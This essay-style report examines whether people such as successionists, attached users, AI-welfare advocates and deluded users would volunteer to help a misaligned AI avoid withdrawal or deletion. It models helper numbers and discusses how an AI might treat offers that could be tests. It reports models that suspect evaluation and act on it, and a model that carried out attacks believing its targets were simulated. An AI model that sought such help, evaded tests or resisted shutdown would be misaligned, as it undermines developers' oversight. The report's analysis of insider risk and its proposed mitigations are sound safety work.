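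Davidson calls AI takeover a serious risk and doesn't suggest that anyone should help one. But his comparison could matter to an employee who believed his company's leaders or his government were about to use AI to seize power. Nathan Laatsch offered secrets to a foreign government because he had lost faith in his own. Someone who felt the same way might decide a disobedient AI was the lesser evil.

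A later essay from Forethought goes further, arguing that people should aim for "a kind of handoff" in which the right AIs make most high-stakes moral decisions. Its author worries mainly about handing those decisions to the wrong AIs. One reader objected on Forethought's site that nobody should trust an AI's moral reasoning until the AI has shown virtue while facing real pain and possible extinction.

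Whether humans should willingly step aside became a public debate in November 2026, as Mills (2026) described in the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions from people. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

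Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the report the same day. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He was more open to letting AI do particular tasks by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

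Even the view that Axios attributed to the employees concerns people deciding to hand over power, not a misaligned AI taking it against its developers' wishes. A supporter of an orderly handover might well be among the first to object to such a takeover.

### People attached to a particular model

Some users care about a particular AI system without holding any theory about the future of intelligence. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users who had come to rely on GPT-4o for company or creative work protested loudly, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests.

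This is probably the clearest case so far of many people acting, without being told to, to keep an AI system running. They lawfully petitioned, complained and cancelled subscriptions, and succeeded for a time. A misaligned AI facing withdrawal would benefit from a similar campaign whether or not it had sought one.

These users wanted GPT-4o, and many of them disliked its replacement, so an unfamiliar AI could not have counted on their help. They also thought of themselves as customers asking a company to keep a product, or as friends asking it to spare a companion. Few would have had reason to think they were helping a system against humanity. A misaligned AI may benefit more easily from such people than from successionists, because people like these can help it without approving of its goals or even knowing that it has any.

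### People who believe AIs are wronged

Others would help an AI because they think it is a victim. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, the company's language model, was sentient, as Nitasha Tiku reported in the Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. Lemoine published his conversations with the model, and Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and later dismissed him.

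Lemoine also said that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and that he had invited one to his home to talk to it. If so, he was a volunteer when he first took up LaMDA's cause but was responding to a request when he found the lawyer. Most experts thought he was mistaken about LaMDA, which produced its pleas by continuing the text he gave it. His case still shows that an employee may break his employer's rules and risk his job for an AI he believes is suffering.

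Someone who worries about the welfare of AI might help a system they knew to be misaligned, just as someone might help a prisoner escape cruel treatment without believing him innocent. They wouldn't need to think the AI was wise or fit to rule. Most people with this concern would presumably seek laws or better treatment instead, as most people who care about animals do.

### Deluded users

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes a pattern she found in many online accounts. Most of them involved GPT-4o and began around April 2025. In long conversations, a chatbot takes on a mystical persona and often talks about spirals and awakening. The user comes to believe he has discovered or woken a conscious being. He may then publish manifestos for AI rights, set up a forum or website, or share prompts meant to produce the same persona in other chatbots.

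Lopez calls the personas parasitic because they seem to use people to spread themselves. This doesn't require a plan, because prompts that happen to make people share them will become more common, as chain letters do. She noticed that many of the users had taken psychedelic drugs, had a history of mental illness or brain injury, or were already drawn to mysticism. But she drew her cases from what people posted, so they can't show how common the pattern is or what usually causes it.

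Many of these users fit the third premise badly because the chatbot had encouraged or asked them to do what they did, which makes them closer to recruits than volunteers. Their cases are better evidence against the premise that asking for help has serious drawbacks. They also suggest that deluded helpers would be unreliable, since a man who believes a chatbot is a god may obey any persona that claims to be one.

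### People who hope for money or favour

Most volunteer spies wanted money, and some people would surely help an AI for the same reason. But John Walker knew that the Soviet Union had money and paid for secrets. Someone considering helping an AI unasked has to guess that it will notice and that it can and will pay. If the AI has to advertise a reward, it takes a risk that relying on volunteers was supposed to avoid.

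Someone might help an AI they expect to win, hoping it will favour them afterwards. This takes even more trust, because once the AI had won, it would need them much less, and they couldn't make it keep a promise. Some people may still hope for a place in the future. A biologist at the New York symposium told Vox's reporter that only a select group would make the transition when humans merged with AI. The reporter suspected that this group would be the sort of people who attend such events.

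### What the surveys measure

No survey seems to have asked people whether they would help an AI against its developer. The closest evidence is about related beliefs and habits, and includes a Gallup study that 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2021), and *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025) by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues. OpenAI also published estimates from ChatGPT conversations in October 2025. The only evidence on successionism is what Andrew Critch, the AI researcher who named it, recalls about people he had talked to.

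| Group | Sample | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successionists | AI professionals with whom Critch had discussed extinction, by 2024 | Argued that human extinction from AI would be acceptable, or good | Over 5%, and about another 5% |
| People who prefer AI rule | 2,769 people in 11 countries, 2021 | Would give some parliamentary seats to an algorithm | 51% of Europeans |
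| Attached users | Over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 2026 | Had used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Attached users | ChatGPT users active in a given week, 2025 | Messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% |
| People who believe AIs are wronged | US adults, 2023 | Believed that some existing AI was sentient | 20% |
| People who believe AIs are wronged | US adults, 2023 | Supported legal rights for sentient AI | 38% |
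| Deluded users | ChatGPT users active in a given week, 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| People who hope for money or favour | None | None | None |

One figure for attachment is more than 200 times the other, mainly because they measure different things. Gallup's 33 per cent may include teenagers who have tried a companion chatbot only once, whereas OpenAI used its own software to look for signs of unhealthy attachment. Gallup found more loneliness among those who used AI as a friend, but about 93 per cent of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship.

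The other large percentages are also weak evidence of willingness to help a misaligned AI. Europeans who would replace some politicians with an algorithm may be expressing contempt for politicians. Someone can support rights for sentient AI without believing that any AI is sentient. Psychosis in a ChatGPT user may be unrelated to ChatGPT.

Critch's figures are the most worrying, because they concern people who work on AI, but he didn't choose those people at random. People with strong views on extinction may have been more likely to discuss it with him.

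### From sympathy to action

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If 0.15 per cent of them were attached to it, that would be 1.2 million people. The earlier example assumed one spy for every 61,000 American clearance holders. If attached users broke the law for an AI at the same rate, about 20 people worldwide would do so.

If 20,000 people work at the leading AI companies and 10 per cent of them are successionists, that makes 2,000 successionists. At the same rate, the chance that at least one of them would act is about 3 per cent. The chance would be lower if each first had to judge this particular AI worthy.

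The true rates could be much higher, because these groups consist of people who already feel something for AI, while clearance holders in general have no special wish to help a foreign power. If one in 1,000 were willing to act, that would be 1,200 users and two employees. Much of what an AI might want is also legal, such as a campaign against its withdrawal, so helping it would attract people who would never commit a crime.

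The third premise is therefore quite likely true for small, lawful acts by ordinary users, as the campaign for GPT-4o suggests. It is much less certain for serious, secret help from people inside AI companies. The nearest example is Lemoine, who acted in public for a system that showed no sign of having a plan.

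## Whether volunteers would have the access, skill and reliability an AI needs

The users who campaigned for GPT-4o could only ask OpenAI to keep it, because they had no access to the computers that ran it. To do more than protest, a sympathiser needs a position that lets him do something the AI cannot do alone, and the skill to do it. He must also be reliable.

### People with useful access

Some staff at AI companies can change a model, copy it or decide when to withdraw it. Data-centre operators control the machines it runs on, and officials can delay or block an order to shut it down. People with their own money or computing equipment can let an AI use them without asking an employer. Most people in the large sympathetic groups described earlier are ordinary users who hold none of these positions.

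The number of people with useful access depends on what the AI needs. RAND, an American research organisation, points out that developers can keep a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, on secured central servers. The insights behind a model are harder to protect because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Few people may therefore be able to copy a model, even if many know something about how it works.

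Some people with access are not employees. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), a newsletter article, describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which a contractor's access let unauthorised users reach the company's Mythos Preview model.

An AI may also have useful access of its own. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that models working inside government agencies can pose the same insider risks as human staff. An AI in that position would need a volunteer only for things its own permissions didn't cover.

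### A hypothetical estimate

No one seems to have published a count of the people with relevant access, or of the sympathisers among them, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 10,000 people have relevant access, 1 per cent of them sympathise strongly with AI, and 5 per cent of those sympathisers are willing to act. That gives 100 sympathisers and five helpers.

| People with access | Strongly sympathetic | Sympathisers willing to act | Expected helpers | Chance of at least one |
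|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 5% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 50% | 5,000 | over 99.9% |

Every figure is ten times lower than in the first row in one of the last two rows and ten times higher in the other, and their answers differ by a factor of a million. Someone who chose figures to suit an argument could reach almost any conclusion.

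The share willing to act is probably the hardest of the three to estimate. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a forum post, notes that companies rarely report insider cases because they fear for their reputations, and that most jurisdictions don't require them to. Five helpers among 10,000 people is one in 2,000, about 30 times the rate of spying assumed earlier for American clearance holders. At the clearance holders' rate, a group of 10,000 would have only about a 15 per cent chance of including even one helper.

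Sympathisers may also be concentrated in a few jobs. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 people are AI researchers, and 5 per cent of them sympathise strongly, compared with 0.1 per cent of the other 8,000. The expected number of helpers is still about five, but nearly all of them are researchers. An AI that needed a technician or an official would have at best a one in three chance of finding one who would help.

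A few helpers could still matter a great deal, as John Walker did to the KGB. But the KGB could use secrets from almost any part of the American government, so it gained from whoever walked in. An AI trying to avoid deletion next week would need a helper who could prevent it. If only 20 of the 10,000 people could do that, there would be about a 1 per cent chance that any of them was willing to help.

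A sympathiser could try to move into a more useful job, as Kim Philby did, but that would take years, and by then the developer might have replaced the AI he wanted to help.

### How much AI can teach a novice

An AI can now explain a task step by step to a sympathiser without expertise, who might once have been of little use. Researchers have tested how much this helps, mainly because they worry about novices learning dangerous biology.

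*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work out a series of tasks without a teacher. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

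So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Of the AI users, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, although that difference could be due to chance. More of them also got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their range is 0.74 to 2.62 times.

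The models could explain routine procedures, but they often gave wrong answers when people had to choose the right materials. People who used AI more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment.

These results may understate what current AI can do. The models in the trial are more than a year old, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes AI systems matching or surpassing human experts in a growing number of fields. Other studies have tested novices only at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, gave written and multiple-choice questions to people from fields such as English and philosophy, and coding tasks to people who could already program. Such tests measure what people can work out with AI, which may differ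 greatly from what they can do with their hands.

A volunteer may need little coaching for computer work, because a current AI can do much of the task itself. He would be useful mainly for his authorisation or his physical presence, which coaching can't give him. In AISI's security test, for example, the agent still needed a maintainer to approve its code.

Lack of skill therefore seems likely to limit volunteers less than lack of access. People with the best access usually have the necessary skills, because their employers hired them for those skills. Coaching mostly helps outsiders, so it would add more people to the wider crowd in a group like the IT Army than to its skilled core.

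Suppose each of the five hypothetical helpers had a 25% chance of being able to do a certain task unaided. Coaching that made success 1.4 times as likely would raise the expected number who could do it from 1.25 to 1.75. The coaching would also require them to talk to an AI, whose developer might be able to read the conversations.

### An AI's doubts about an offer

Someone who offers to help an AI against its developer may be a researcher testing it, a prankster, or a fantasist who has invented his access. An intelligence service has the same problem with a walk-in, but a smaller share of the AI's offers would probably be genuine. Suppose it receives 10,000 offers and only five come from genuine volunteers with useful access. A check that accepts 80 per cent of those five and 1 per cent of the rest would let through four genuine volunteers and about 100 other people.

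A developer can also make false offers with little effort, because a researcher can send an AI thousands of versions of the same one. The developer would probably catch even an AI that accepted only one test offer in 1,000.

Recent models often suspect they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research.

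This doesn't show that the model can tell a test from a real offer. It was in a test, but it only considered that possibility, without concluding that it was true. Its suspicion would be very informative if it had the same thought in only 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, but almost useless if it did so in 90 per cent of them.

Anthropic has also looked for cases in which such suspicion affected what its models did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's published assessment of Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity indicated that it had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or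 by how much.

A misaligned AI that expected some offers of help to be tests would have good reason to refuse them. If accepting a fake offer could lead its developer to retrain or withdraw it, the AI might turn away nearly everyone, including the few genuine volunteers. Developers could encourage this caution by testing often, much as the KGB made the CIA wary of real volunteers by sending fake ones, known as dangles.

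But suspicion can also make an AI less careful. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI security test in which an agent had targeted a real open-source project. The model, an earlier one called Mythos 5, frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently carried out attacks that it said would harm real people when the researchers asked it directly. An AI that reasoned this way about a volunteer might accept help from a real person with useful access because it thought nothing was at stake.

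Suspicion also makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. If a model refuses a tester's offer only because it recognises the test, it might still accept a real offer.

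Some help doesn't depend on the AI accepting an offer. An official who delays a shutdown gives the AI more time whether or not it knows about or trusts him. The AI's suspicion of volunteers therefore protects better against those who need instructions than against those who act on their own.

Genuine volunteers can also be unreliable, like the IT Army subscribers who gradually left or William Kampiles, who gave himself away. If each of the five hypothetical helpers had an even chance of losing interest, losing his job or getting caught before the AI needed him, two or three would be left on average. An AI that had never been in contact with them might not know which ones were left.

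### What AI companies do about insiders

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and some former employees were not surprised. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers think AI companies need tighter controls on which employees can access sensitive information.

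Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring more people to deal with insider threats. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, cites counts by the data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic's recruitment for insider-threat work rose from 14 positions in 2025 to 33 in 2026, and OpenAI's rose from nine to 22. One senior OpenAI job requires eight years of investigative experience and an American security clearance. The investigator has to piece together evidence from computer logs, access records and interviews, and check suppliers.

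Much of this effort is directed at foreign spies. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) quotes the head of the security company Strider as saying that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Controls against these spies could also catch an employee who copied files to help an AI. They would do much less to stop a sympathetic official or someone who owned his own computers.

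Security advisers cited by 虎嗅网 recommend checking employees' backgrounds, social media and finances, and giving them lie-detector tests. Searching for sympathisers would be a poor use of these checks. Even if a company identified all 100 sympathisers in the hypothetical estimate without error, 95 of them would never act. Treating all 100 as suspects would be unfair and could give some of them the kind of grievance that Shaw and Sellers warn about.

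Limiting what one person can do alone works whatever that person's opinions are. In the earlier example, there was about a 1 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 people who could prevent a deletion would help the AI. If preventing it took two of them, the chance that at least two were willing would be about one in 21,000. That assumes sympathisers are scattered at random, whereas real ones might be friends or work in the same team.

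The Trump administration's AI task force has agreed deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has promised to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Each is also to announce a timetable for technical safety controls by that date. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

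These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. None of the listed commitments mentions vetting staff, but they could still make a volunteer's work harder, because a team that monitors a model might notice an unauthorised change even if it didn't know who made it. An auditor could also ask how many people can make such changes.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that government insider-risk programmes were built around human staff and have not yet adapted to AI models that may pose the same risks. An investigator who assumes that a leak must benefit a foreign state or a journalist might not consider whether it benefited an AI.

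IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and that they send the indicators of insider threats to regulators confidentially. If those indicators included the number of people with sensitive access, regulators could replace at least the first invented figure in the estimate with a real one.
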